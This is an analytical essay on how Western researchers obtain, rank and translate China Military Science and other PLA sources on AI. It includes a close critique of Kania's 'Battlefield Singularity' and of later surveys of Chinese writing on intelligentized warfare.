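# How Western analysts use the journal China Military Science to interpret Chinese military thinking on AI

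## The journal, and how foreign analysts obtain, rank and translate it

*China Military Science* (中国军事科学) is the journal of the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the research institute that advises China's military leadership on strategy and doctrine. The Central Military Commission (CMC), a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Oriprobe's *China Military Science*, a vendor's listing for foreign buyers, names the academy and China's military science society as the journal's joint organizers and describes its contents as long, high-level military papers.

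The journal's readers are PLA officers. *The Chinese Way of War* (Thomas 2020), a study for the US Army that drew on more than 400 of the journal's titles, compared it with *Joint Force Quarterly* and *Parameters*, where American officers and academics argue about strategy. It covers Sun Tzu, Marx and Mao, as well as logistics, early warning and psychological warfare. PLA strategists write for it, and they sometimes criticise their own institution. Li Bingyan complained in 2002 that a cultural taste for trickery, with too little interest in science, had held China back, and he urged colleagues to borrow from Western military science. This was one side of a professional argument rather than an order. Thomas counted 21 articles on high-tech war in the journal between 1999 and 2003, compared with three on active defence (the PLA's long-standing strategy) and one on Mao's People's War. He inferred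 that the PLA's attention had shifted, though strictly the count shows only what the editors chose to print.

Outsiders read the journal because they lack better sources. The PLA has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is no recent combat record to study. In a 2020 RAND Corporation study, *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, Burke, Gunness and colleagues therefore treat the concepts in Chinese military literature as the best indication of how the PLA would fight. Formal doctrine is in combat regulations, which Chinese authors mention but the PLA does not release.

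There is even less on AI. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, reported that the PLA had yet to define its central AI concept, let alone adopt a plan for it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that the PLA has released no official guidance on the concept and that the definitions in circulation are "purposefully vague". The definitions are plainly vague, but CSET is inferring that this is deliberate. In November 2020 the CMC issued trial guidelines on joint operations and gave the spread of intelligent and unmanned weapons as one reason. But the PLA has not released the full text, as Morris (2026) points out in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*.

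### Informatized and intelligentized warfare

Informatized warfare (信息化战争) is the PLA's term for war in which information technology and networks are decisive. In its 2004 strategic guidelines, the Party told the PLA to prepare for "local wars under informatized conditions"; in 2015 Xi shortened this to "informatized local wars". Burke and colleagues think dropping "conditions" marked a shift from treating information as a condition to cope with to treating it as an instrument for winning. The theory is roughly that each side fights as a network of sensors, command posts, weapons and support, so a commander who blinds the enemy's sensors and cuts its command links can paralyse the whole network without destroying most of its forces. The PLA therefore stresses seizing control of information early and striking a few carefully chosen nodes.

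Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for the next stage of warfare, in which AI is as central as information technology is now. "Intelligentization" is the move towards it, which RAND (2026) defines more briefly as the integration of AI into military operations and strategy. According to the Chinese writings that Burke and colleagues read, contests between algorithms will replace contests between systems, and the side with the better algorithms will dominate. Most PLA scholars at that time did not expect AI to replace human commanders completely. They pictured a "digital staff officer" that would gather intelligence, work out the enemy's intentions and monitor operations.

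The stages overlap. The 14th Five-Year Plan, quoted by CSET, directed the military to speed up the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". An author who writes about AI may therefore be describing a distant form of war or software that a headquarters could use next year, and readers can't tell which from the term alone.

### Ranking the sources

Burke and colleagues start from a hierarchy of ideas. The Party's military guiding theory is at the top. It runs from Marx through Mao to Xi, and each leader adds to it. The strategic guiding principles and the military strategy, which the CMC issues, come next. The strategy has for decades been active defence, which is defensive in its overall aims and often offensive in its operations. Operational concepts and doctrine are below that, and the CMC and the AMS develop them to turn principles into ways of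 fighting.

An analyst still has to work out where each document belongs. A speech by Xi goes at the top. It commits the Party but tends to set goals without giving methods. At the 2017 Party congress, for example, Xi called for a fully modernized force by 2035 and a world-class one by mid-century. Defence white papers, published by the State Council's information office, belong with strategy. They give the government's public position, and the most recent one dates from July 2019.

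The textbook *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) combines strategy and doctrine. Serving theorists write it and PLA colleges teach from it, so it is good evidence of what officers learn, though commanders are not required to follow it. The AMS produced the 2013 edition. The National Defense University (NDU), the PLA's senior school for officers, produced the 2020 edition, which the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) has translated into English. A contributor to the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief Volume 25 Issue 21* calls the 2020 edition the PLA's most authoritative source on military strategy. Morris considers the 2013 edition more authoritative because of its detail and its authors, and thinks the NDU's version mostly repeats older thinking despite new sections on technology. Morris has the better case on general strategy, since the AMS also helps to write doctrine,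 but the 2020 edition's later date gives it some advantage on AI.

An article in *China Military Science* ranks lower. Burke and colleagues say that Chinese scholarly work in general does not necessarily represent official policy, but does represent the thinking that likely informed it. It is sensible to cite the journal in the same way, as evidence of what people near the drafting of doctrine were considering. A newspaper commentary ranks lower still. *PLA Daily* is the CMC's official newspaper, but a signed piece in it is still the work of its author. *China military watch*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, places such writing below doctrine and gives the example of Tang Jiaming's article on catching an enemy unprepared. Tang tells readers to complete the cycle of detection, judgement, decision and action faster than the opponent.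 The article helps show what the PLA wants its officers to think about, but provides little evidence of what any unit can do.

Analysts use the word "authoritative" in three ways. In the strict sense, an authoritative text states an institution's position rather than its author's opinion. Bassler and Noon use this sense when they call the theorists' writings on AI "not authoritative". Morris uses the word to compare journals, calling *China Military Science* and *Military Art*, another AMS journal, arguably the most authoritative of their kind. Burke and colleagues use it more broadly, to cover media and scholarly sources as well. All three uses are defensible, but a reader who confuses them risks mistaking an officer's opinion for policy.

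The highest-ranked texts also have the least to offer on AI. The PLA's one authoritative textbook on campaigns dates from 2006, before the turn to intelligentized warfare. The edition of *Science of Military Strategy* that Morris considers best is 13 years old, and PLA participants at an unofficial dialogue suggested to Morris that neither the AMS nor the NDU has a new one coming. Analysts studying the PLA's views on AI therefore have to rely on journals and newspapers, and find some way to judge how much weight each article deserves.

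Analysts usually start with the author's post. When the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute translated *Building a World-Class Navy in a Comprehensive Way* (Liu and Jia, 2024), an article from an AMS history journal, the institute's director noted that both authors belonged to the Chinese navy's research institute and so "likely have insights" into the requirements behind the future fleet. The hedge is appropriate, because a post shows access to a discussion but not whether the author's view prevailed.

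An editorial byline can carry more weight because it shows that the journal itself is publishing under its own name. In 2016 the editorial department of *China Military Science* signed a report on a workshop about the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol and its implications for military command. The byline is good evidence that the journal of the PLA's main doctrinal institute took the subject seriously. But the Chinese title calls the piece a summary of viewpoints, so each view in it is still that of the person who expressed it.

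Burke and colleagues trust their reconstruction of PLA concepts largely because the same ideas recur across textbooks, journals and teaching materials. This repetition is the strongest evidence when the authors work in different institutions and give different reasons. It adds very little when officers are all repeating a phrase from one speech by Xi.

Analysts should not give a text more weight because it is vivid. Bassler and Noon found one Chinese author who thought that Star Wars would "become a reality". *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, published by the US-based maritime security forum CIMSEC, warns about PLA officers who theorize "loosely and grandiosely" about information warfare and often speak only for themselves. An English translation does not make a text more authoritative either. Erickson (2026) includes the Naval War College's notice of an article on submarines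 from the magazine *Shipborne Weapons*. In it, the college tells readers that the magazine is not an official journal and that the author writes under a pseudonym. The college translated the article anyway because the author seemed well informed.

High rank does not make a statement true, either. The 2019 white paper stated that China was only then emerging from mechanization. Thomas calls this admission "a total fabrication" and attributes it to the old stratagem of appearing weak when strong. He may be right, but if an analyst treats admissions of weakness as proof of strength, no statement could count as evidence of weakness.

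### Getting hold of the journal

University libraries abroad get Chinese journals largely through China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large commercial database, and its distributor East View in Minneapolis. Military journals fall under CNKI's Series G, which covers politics, military affairs and law, according to SFU Library's catalogue record for *China Academic Journals (series F and G)*. CNKI ran into two separate problems in 2022 and 2023, one over copyright and one over data security.

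Copyright problems affected journals first. China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of CNKI in May 2022, and in the aftermath some articles disappeared from its journals database. By 27 January 2023 SFU's librarians were warning users that content from a minority of journals might be temporarily unavailable.

China's internet regulator investigated CNKI over security in 2022 and, according to Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study*, accused the company of exposing sensitive information about major projects and key technologies. New oversight rules followed in March 2023. From 1 April CNKI suspended full-text downloads of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, but journals were not on the list in the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that alarm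 in Beijing over American think tank reports had helped to prompt the restrictions. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* acknowledges that CSET was one of the think tanks the newspaper mentioned.

Most of this access came back. The California Digital Library, which licenses databases for the University of California, announced in *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) that service had begun returning in mid-March 2024 and should be complete by late April for the databases its campuses had lost. It added that the security audit had never affected the journals database, although CNKI was still withholding some articles for copyright review. East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2023), as updated in April 2024, lists theses, proceedings and statistical yearbooks among the restored collections, but not patents. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening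 Information Fog*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reported that some national security journals remained inaccessible.

When CNKI withdraws an article, it can also remove the index entry, so that a search no longer shows that the article exists. The librarians protested against this practice in 2023. Anyone who counts articles can't tell from the search results whether censors removed some of the articles on a topic or officers stopped writing about it.

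Morris wrote in July 2026 that *China Military Science* "appears to have stopped" being available to the public, but gives neither a date nor a cause. The April 2023 suspension is an unlikely cause, since it did not cover journals and CNKI has largely reversed it. A general tightening of controls on military information is more likely. In February 2025 China's internet regulator published measures against spreading undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons tests, exercises and the structure of units. The PLA had closed off its air force and navy newspapers some years earlier. Foreign collections still hold back issues of the journal, but they have gaps. Thomas, for example, had nothing from before 1999.

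### Translation

For decades, Americans who could not read Chinese relied on the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a CIA operation that translated foreign media and sold much of the output to libraries. The CIA ended the public version in 2013, and according to Morris, its successor has been largely closed to outsiders since 2016. Research institutes have filled part of the gap. CSET publishes English translations of Chinese documents on technology policy, including AI. CASI concentrates on the PLA in its series *In Their Own Words*, which it says it publishes because the Party and the PLA regard Chinese characters as their "first cipher". CASI tells readers that the translations combine expert work with machine translation, so anyone basing a claim on a single phrase should check the original Chinese.

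CASI says it aims to get the most information to the most people, and it releases translations as it finishes them. That aim concerns volume more than selection, which may introduce most of the distortion. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* compares 335 Chinese texts with their English versions in Interpret: China, an archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The study attributes the ideological slant more to the institution's choice and presentation of texts than to systematic mistranslation. It covers only one archive, which isn't military, but selection probably affects military translation too, because a confident article about drone swarms is more appealing to translate than a dull one about data formats.

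Machine translation has greatly lowered the language barrier. Morris agrees but argues that human analysts still have to weigh authors and institutions, separate doctrine from speculation, and keep terms consistent. The last task is the easiest to automate, given a good glossary. Access is a more persistent problem, because analysts can't translate issues that nobody outside China can obtain.

English translations of the term 智能化 vary. 智能 means intelligence, and the suffix 化 works like "-ization". The official English version of China's 2015 defence white paper uses "smart", as does Qi (2022) in *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability*, published in a Peking University journal. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, prefer "intelligent". The Naval War College series that includes Liu and Jia also uses "intelligent" and prints the romanized Chinese, *zhinenghua*,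 beside it. Elsa Kania, the American analyst who wrote the 2017 report "Battlefield Singularity", chose "intelligentization" to match official translations in journals such as *China Military Science*, but was open to other suggestions.

Kania's version is ugly, but it keeps the sense of a process and preserves the series that Chinese readers hear in mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. "Smart" loses both and suggests smartphones. But such an odd English word looks like a technical term with a fixed meaning, and Kania wrote in 2021 that PLA authors use it in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways. Kania's 2017 essay in The Strategy Bridge, *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, contains an example. Kania presents intelligentized warfare as a stage beyond informatization, then cites Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatization department, who considers intelligentization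 the third phase of the information revolution, after digitalization and networking.

These choices affect searches as well as style. An English search for "intelligentized" will miss everything filed under "smart". The journal's own English is not always a reliable guide either. Kania noticed that its English title for the 2016 AlphaGo workshop report is not a literal translation of the Chinese, so sorting the journal's articles by its English table of contents can mislead.

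## How "Battlefield Singularity" built its claims from Chinese sources

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) tried to establish a baseline for what outsiders could know about the PLA's plans for AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 28 November 2017. Its 335 endnotes let a reader trace most of the claims to a particular source, usually a Chinese one.

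In a short note on method, Kania lists the kinds of open Chinese-language material she reviewed, including press reports, government plans, articles by civilian and military scholars, and technical publications. She describes her review as initial and "not comprehensive". She gives no search terms or rule for ranking sources, so readers have to use the endnotes to judge how much evidence supports each claim. Her broad definition of AI covers robotic swarms and rule-based expert systems as well as machine learning, so drone displays and neural networks can both count as evidence.

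"Battlefield Singularity" mainly concludes that the PLA expects AI to move warfare from its informatized stage to an intelligentized one, and hopes to overtake the United States during that shift. The paper expects the PLA to use AI in unmanned weapons, intelligence analysis, war-gaming and training, information warfare, and support for commanders' decisions. It suggests that the PLA's approach might differ from the American one because China was pushing civilian and military researchers to share their work, the PLA's idea of intelligentization was so broad, and PLA theorists cared so much about command. It also suggests that the PLA might be more willing to take humans out of the loop. The paper describes its analysis as "necessarily somewhat speculative".

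### The twelve notes that cite the journal

"Battlefield Singularity" cites *China Military Science* in 12 of its 335 notes, which refer to only three items. Five notes cite the editors' summary of the 2016 workshop on AlphaGo and military command (notes 10, 15, 61, 63 and 83). Six cite a July 2016 article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya on command in an intelligentized era (notes 96, 220, 226, 236, 249 and 252). Note 70 cites Major General Wang Kebin's 2015 article on informatization. Some of Kania's most general claims nevertheless depend on the journal.

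Kania relies most on the workshop summary, which she cites in five notes for three claims. She cites it at note 10, in her executive summary, and again at note 61, in the body of the report, for the statement that the PLA expects AI to transform warfare. Notes 15 and 63 form a similar pair, for the claim that the PLA fears a new "generational gap" between its forces and the American military. Note 83 supports the more modest claim that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol prompted high-level PLA meetings.

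Note 61 adds a second source, an online article by Yang Xueshan that Kania calls "reasonably authoritative". But Yang was a former deputy head of the civilian Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so he could not speak for the PLA. The article's title, "Intelligentization is the Core of Informatization", also fits poorly with the idea that intelligentization is a stage after informatization.

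A workshop summary is better evidence of interest in AI than one officer's essay, because a workshop requires more people to take the subject seriously. According to Kania's note 83, the participants came from the AMS, which drafts doctrine; the NDU, which teaches senior officers; and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which does much of the PLA's technical research and works on command software. Since all three sent people to discuss a board game, interest in AI clearly extends beyond one author.

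This supports note 83 strongly and note 10 less strongly, because a summary of viewpoints represents only the people who held them. Kania doesn't attribute any view to a named participant, so readers can't tell whether one speaker or most of the participants feared a generational gap.

Still, the claim about the gap has held up well. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, quotes China's 2019 defence white paper on the risks of "technology surprise and a growing technological generation gap". The journal had printed this worry in 2016, so its readers would have had a fair idea of what the white paper would say on this point three years later. The worry need not have originated at the workshop, since Xi was already urging the PLA in 2014 to close the gap with the United States.

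"Battlefield Singularity" cites Wang's article for only one sentence, on the three phases of China's information revolution. Kania could have made more of the article's date. She writes that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee, a game rather than a war, had deeply informed the PLA's current thinking on AI, but Wang was already describing intelligentization in 2015, the year before that match. In another note, Kania says that Pang Hongliang, an NDU professor, had been writing about this kind of warfare since the early 2000s and had published a book on it. AlphaGo probably gave an existing idea a much larger audience. If so, the burst of articles in 2016 shows when the idea became popular more than where it came from.

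Kania uses Guo and Si's article more narrowly, almost entirely on command and war-gaming. She cites it for her statements that the need for faster thinking in battle could increase reliance on AI, that war games might be used to study fights between humans and machines, and that big data and machine learning might one day enter the PLA's main command platform. Both authors were at the NDU, where Guo directed a department for research on information operations and command training. These uses are sensible because the authors were writing about their own jobs and Kania mostly says "could" or "might".

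Two of the six notes support less than the text suggests. At note 236, Kania writes that "prominent PLA thinkers" believe AI's entry into command decisions is inevitable, but the note cites only this article, by two colleagues at one university. Note 249 supports the statement that a "command brain" is a core capability for future warfare. Kania places this statement directly after her account of a system that Liu Zhong's team at NUDT had built, which admirers called an "external brain" for commanders. The two claims come from different institutions, and Kania says she found no detailed information on what Liu's system could do, but a quick reader could easily conclude that the PLA had started to build the command brain Guo and Si wanted.

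### Sources from outside the journal

Kania's best source on command is an article that the CMC's Joint Staff Department published in August 2016 in *Qiushi*, a Party journal. The department called for AI in the PLA's joint command system and cited AlphaGo's win as a demonstration of what AI could do there. Because the department signed the article, it is authoritative in the strict sense, unlike the three journal items. The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017 also listed support for command decisions among the intended military uses. Without the 2016 issues of *China Military Science*, Kania could still have shown that the PLA wanted AI to help its commanders, but she would have lost most of the detail about why.

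Newspaper articles supply much of the rest. Kania cites one *PLA Daily* piece, "Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Commanders?" by Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, in seven notes, one more than Guo and Si. Chen and Zhou compare the Go player to a general and expect AI to speed up command, but they also warn that the PLA lacks suitable data for training algorithms, especially data on its opponents, and that the art of command cannot yet be automated. Kania deserves credit for reporting both the expectations and the doubts, because the endnote would have looked the same if she had left the doubts out.

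For the state of Chinese technology, Kania relies on company announcements, patents and official media. Her evidence on drone swarms includes test flights of 67 and then 119 fixed-wing aircraft, a computer-generated sequence in which a swarm destroys a missile launcher, and a display of a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, which she saw at Beijing's Military Museum in August 2017. The test flights are evidence that Chinese engineers could fly many small aircraft together, but the animation and the museum display are evidence only of what the exhibitors wanted visitors to imagine. Kania said that outsiders could not judge how sophisticated these systems were without more technical detail.

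Some of her evidence came from conversations with PLA academics, who told her that instructors were starting to bring AI into their teaching on future warfare. An NDU academic asked her about Deep Green, an American research programme on software to help commanders choose a course of action, and she took the question as confirmation of an interest she had already seen in print. Such conversations are a useful check on published articles, though other researchers can't repeat them.

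Eight notes in "Battlefield Singularity" cite nothing and only offer to supply sources on request. Six of them support statements that the PLA or its navy is funding some line of research, such as data links for swarms or decision software for fighter pilots. Kania may have had good reason to withhold these documents, since Chinese web pages tend to disappear once foreigners cite them. But spending is better evidence of intent than an essay is, and readers can't check these funding claims without requesting the sources.

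### The singularity of the title

The "singularity" in Kania's title is the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the speed of combat. She attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", but her notes for it (16 and 91 to 93) all refer to one commentary, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published it on the website China Military Online on 18 March 2016, the same month as the match.

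Chen's commentary is a much weaker source than the workshop summary. Chen worked at a command college for army officers, not at the AMS, and the commentary appeared under Chen's own name on a news site. Kania cites no second author who expected a singularity. Guo and Si support only the milder idea that faster combat will push commanders to rely more on AI. Kania's wording in the text is careful enough, because "certain" thinkers could be very few, but the report's title gives one officer's speculation more prominence than anything in the journal.

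As Kania summarizes Chen, commanders would no longer approve each action but would keep the final authority to decide, an arrangement PLA authors call a human "on the loop". Machines would do most of the fighting, while humans remained planners, administrators and commanders. Her technical evidence fits this arrangement better than it fits full autonomy. For example, one patent from NUDT covers a system that lets a single operator control several drones.

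### The claim about humans out of the loop

Kania's most contested judgment goes further than Chen does. She writes in the executive summary that the PLA could prove less averse than the United States to taking humans out of the loop. In the body she says there is "recognition within the PLA" that the mental demands of future war could require it. Neither sentence has an endnote, though the second has a footnote that hedges the claim.

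Kania infers the judgment from several weaker observations. PLA authors had written little about the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. Public opinion was less likely to restrain the Chinese military than a Western one. Senior PLA officers distrusted their subordinates and used modern communications to bypass them, a habit known as skip-echelon command, so they might welcome machines that followed orders. Kania also quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who predicted that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His prediction reflects an American official's expectations and adds nothing to the Chinese evidence.

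The argument from silence is also weak, because China's military publishes little on many subjects that it presumably discusses. The argument from command culture is weak because officers who will not delegate to a colonel may not delegate to an algorithm either. Kania acknowledged that the same reluctance could leave PLA leaders unwilling to risk losing control to AI. Since this reluctance could push the PLA in either direction, we can't use it to predict which way the PLA will go.

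She put most of her other hedges in the footnotes. She did not use "the PLA" to imply that its leaders held a unified view. The PLA appeared to have no formal strategy for AI, and its technical officers and commanders probably disagreed. She doubted that there was any consensus on removing humans, and noted that cultural and organizational habits might make the PLA less likely to do so. She was struck that PLA thinkers discussed the possibility openly. In the main text, she added that the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon.

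With those qualifications restored, the claim is only that some PLA authors were willing to discuss a step that American officials had publicly ruled out. That was worth reporting, but it isn't evidence that the PLA had chosen the step or was more likely to take it.

Kania had already softened the claim once. In a June 2017 essay for The Strategy Bridge, she wrote that the PLA's organizational habits could incline it to exploit AI fully, without being held back by concerns about keeping humans in the loop. By November she had added the argument that centralized control might have the opposite effect. She had already used the same workshop summary and the same article by Chen in June. Since little of the evidence on this point had changed, the revision seems to come mostly from further thought and from colleagues' comments on her draft.

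### How Kania revised her judgments

In June 2019 Kania testified on Chinese military innovation in AI to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her clearest revision came in the Brookings paper of April 2020, where she found "no clear evidence" that the Chinese military is more inclined than others to remove humans from decisions. She now saw central control as a reason for caution, because Party leaders who hesitate to trust individual officers may be even less willing to trust machines. For nuclear weapons, she thought it all but certain that one human, Xi Jinping, would stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

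She revised her earlier view only in part. She expected the PLA to keep humans in or on the loop in the near term, largely for technical reasons, but thought this could change if human involvement became a handicap in battle. She still found less discussion of human control in Chinese writings than in American ones. But discussion of the law, which had been missing, had begun. In September 2019 the AMS organized a conference on the legal issues that military AI raises.

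Kania had meanwhile grown more sceptical of Chinese diplomacy. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody could switch off, that struck indiscriminately and learned beyond human expectations. A ban on those terms would not require the PLA to give up anything because, as Kania points out, no military appears to want a weapon it can't stop.

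Later texts strengthened Kania's case on intelligentized warfare itself. The 2019 white paper described it as "on the horizon". Xi had told the Party congress in October 2017 to speed up the development of "military intelligentization", and in 2020 Kania treated this as authoritative guidance. She could have used the speech in *Battlefield Singularity*, which came out a month after the congress, but the paper cites it only for the phrase "science and technology superpower" and relies on a workshop summary, a far lower-ranking source, for its central concept.

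Other caveats still hold. In 2020 the CMC had still released no formal policy or strategy for military AI. Kania also reported no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own dictionary's definition of an "AI weapon", although some systems came close. In 2021 she noted in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that "intelligentization" was used inconsistently, which is another reason to be wary of sentences that begin "The PLA anticipates", since writers who use the same word may be anticipating different things.

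### How others used the report

The US Air Force's CASI posted the executive summary of Kania's report on its website and referred readers to CNAS for the rest. In the summary CNAS published, Kania introduces both the singularity and the possible removal of humans from the loop, with some cautious wording but no footnotes. Someone who read only the summary would not have learned that she doubted there was any consensus in the PLA on removing humans.

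The most relevant criticism comes from CSET, which did not name Kania but argued that English-language work on China's military AI had concentrated on leaders' statements and official plans, which are poor guides to what engineers develop and which sceptics can dismiss as "cheap talk". This is only partly fair to *Battlefield Singularity*, which relied on the State Council's plan and senior officers' speeches but also used patents, technical papers and essays by mid-ranking officers. CSET proposed reading more of what PLA officers write. Kania had been doing that since 2017, though she chose her articles one at a time and never counted how many authors took each side.

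## What surveys of many Chinese articles find

Chinese strategists and defence academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and journal articles on AI in war, according to CSET. With that much to choose from, an analyst can find a few officers who hold almost any view, so readers of a report such as Kania's can't tell whether the officers in it are typical. Earlier work could show only that some writers held a view. From about 2020, researchers began to read larger sets of articles so that they could say whether most writers held it or only a minority did.

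A survey's findings mean little unless the researcher states the period, the outlets covered, the search terms and the rule for sorting the results. The period matters because Chinese writing on AI comes in bursts after events such as the AlphaGo match or Xi's 2017 speech. The choice of outlets determines whether the writers are mostly engineers, theorists or journalists. Search terms can accidentally exclude a whole debate. Without a sorting rule, two people can read the same article and count it on opposite sides.

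### Twenty years of titles

Thomas's survey covers the longest period, from 1999 to 2018. He grouped the titles he read in *China Military Science* by the president of the time. High-tech war was a common subject under Jiang Zemin, but the phrase appeared in only three titles under Hu Jintao, while Thomas counted about 102 uses of "information" between 2004 and 2012. Under Xi the journal turned to civil-military integration, the policy of sharing technology and resources between the civilian economy and the PLA. It ran 32 articles on this from 2013 to 2018, compared with fewer than 20 in the Hu years.

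Thomas's counts are rougher than they look. He sometimes counted "soft power" or "network warfare" as "information", and he doesn't say how many articles the journal printed in each period. He was probably working from a selection, because the 400 or so titles he read average only three or four per issue, at six issues a year, yet the first issue of 1999 alone supplied at least five articles on high-tech local war. The change from "high-tech" to "information" is too large for selection to explain, but it also matches a change in the Party's official slogan, so it may reflect editors adopting the approved vocabulary more than officers changing their minds.

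For AI, the study relies mainly on *PLA Daily* articles from March 2018 to March 2020, because Thomas had no tables of contents for *China Military Science* after the last issue of 2018 and very few translations of that year's articles. He concluded from the newspaper articles that AI had become central to how the PLA imagines future war. He may well be right, but the finding is about the newspaper rather than the journal.

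The journal's long run is more useful for showing which ideas are old. In 2002 Wu Chunqiu wrote there that strategy combines objective conditions with "subjective initiative", a leader's ability to understand and change those conditions. A strategist who considered only the conditions would be a fatalist. A 2011 article on fighting styles listed AI among the technologies that were changing war but, in Thomas's summary, still had man in the background "guiding and controlling things". An officer who writes in 2019 that humans will always decide the outcome of wars is repeating a formula that PLA authors used long before AlphaGo, so the statement is weak evidence of what the officer thinks about any particular machine.

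### Agreement and dispute in 52 articles

Pollpeter and Kerrigan, of the American research organization CNA, studied a shorter period and a narrower subject. They searched for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" in articles published between 18 October 2017, the day Xi called for faster military intelligentization, and 1 December 2020. They found 52 articles and coded them by theme. About 36 of these (69 per cent) came from *PLA Daily*, the rest came from five other newspapers, and none came from *China Military Science*. Researchers at AMS, the institute behind the journal, wrote more than a quarter of the articles, but these were all written for newspaper readers.

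The paper does cite two of the journal's articles on cyberspace, from 2014 and early 2017, in its footnotes. They support part of its discussion of cognitive warfare, which means influencing what an enemy perceives and believes. Both are older than the 52 articles in the sample, so not everything in the paper is a finding about those 52.

Writers in the sample broadly agree that AI will speed up the cycle from detection to action, that unmanned systems will do more of the fighting, and that war will spread further into space, the deep sea and the polar regions. They discuss data, algorithms or computing power in 31 of the articles. Some of the emphasis on data comes from a single weekly series on military big data that the AMS ran in *PLA Daily* in the autumn of 2019. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite at least three instalments, which can't really be counted as three independent opinions.

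Chinese writers disagree about what intelligentized warfare is, and few define it. Some expect cheap robots to make war more likely by lowering its cost, while others think AI weapons will be so destructive that states will restrain them. Some predict huge swarms of drones, and others predict smaller, more effective units.

The most important disagreement among the Chinese authors is over human control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that most want humans to stay in command, especially of strategy, while a minority expects machines to replace humans completely because combat will become too fast and complex. They give exact counts for other themes, such as cooperation between humans and machines (34 articles) and ethics (11), but not for this one. They cite six articles on the shift towards full autonomy, but elsewhere in the same chapter they cite five of those six for the view that humans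 will still be needed. For example, they list Chai Shan among the authors who call humans the decisive factor in war, but also cite Chai as expecting command software to work so fast that it replaces humans.

Chai and the others may be distinguishing tactics from strategy, or the next decade from the distant future. Either way, some people are in both the "majority" and the "minority". The strictest position in the paper is that humans should control autonomous weapons at every step. Readers can't find out who held this view because its footnote cites a 1998 book chapter about Chinese emigrants, evidently by mistake.

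A large sample also picks up rumours. One author in 2019 repeated reports that the United States had used a brain-control weapon on Iraqi insurgents and that Russia had a "zombie gun". Thomas found the Russian gun mentioned in a 2016 article in *China Military Science*, by a doctoral supervisor and a student at a medical university. The story appeared there despite the journal's high rank, and its repetition is not evidence that the gun exists.

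### The obstacles that specialists describe

For CSET's study of obstacles to military AI, Sam Bresnick used journals instead of newspapers. Bresnick searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2020 to 2022 in a CNKI snapshot from 30 March 2023, discarded irrelevant results, and read 130 articles in full. The study focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 were by authors who gave no affiliation. *National Defense Technology* published nine of the 59, more than any other journal. *China Military Science* is not among the leading journals in the sample, and CSET's notes cite nothing from it.

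Many of the complaints are about data. The PLA has not fought a war recently, so it lacks recent combat data for training its software, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. Simulations are slow and expensive. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy, writing about naval gunnery, complained that some military data is still on paper and seldom entered into a computer. Chinese authors suggest remedies such as algorithms that learn from small samples and contracts with commercial data firms.

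Another group of complaints concerns trust in the software. Neural networks can't explain their conclusions, slight changes to an input can fool them, and an enemy could corrupt their training data without anyone noticing. The surrounding equipment has problems too. Jamming can cut drones off from their operators, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate at all. A vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Others wrote that a lack of common standards makes it hard to connect systems, and that an autonomous weapon can't be tested in every situation it might meet.

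CSET recognizes that the American military has many of the same problems, but thinks those with data, sensors, standards and testing may be especially relevant to China. Most of the Chinese authors believed the United States was ahead. Two at Tsinghua University wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy", which CSET considers an overstatement.

Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, and the other 71 did not. The study is therefore a poor measure of how worried Chinese specialists are overall, though it is a good guide to what worries them. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, since authors who openly criticize the PLA may damage their careers. That is reasonable, but an engineer may recommend more research on blockchain only to get funding.

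Some of the worries may also be American ones. CSET cites a single article by Zeng Zilin, about the US Army's efforts to adopt AI, in 13 of its notes, on subjects from explainability to training data. The most specific complaints are still convincing, even though Thomas suspects the PLA of pretending to be weak. An article about paper gunnery records is unlikely to have been written to deceive the Pentagon.

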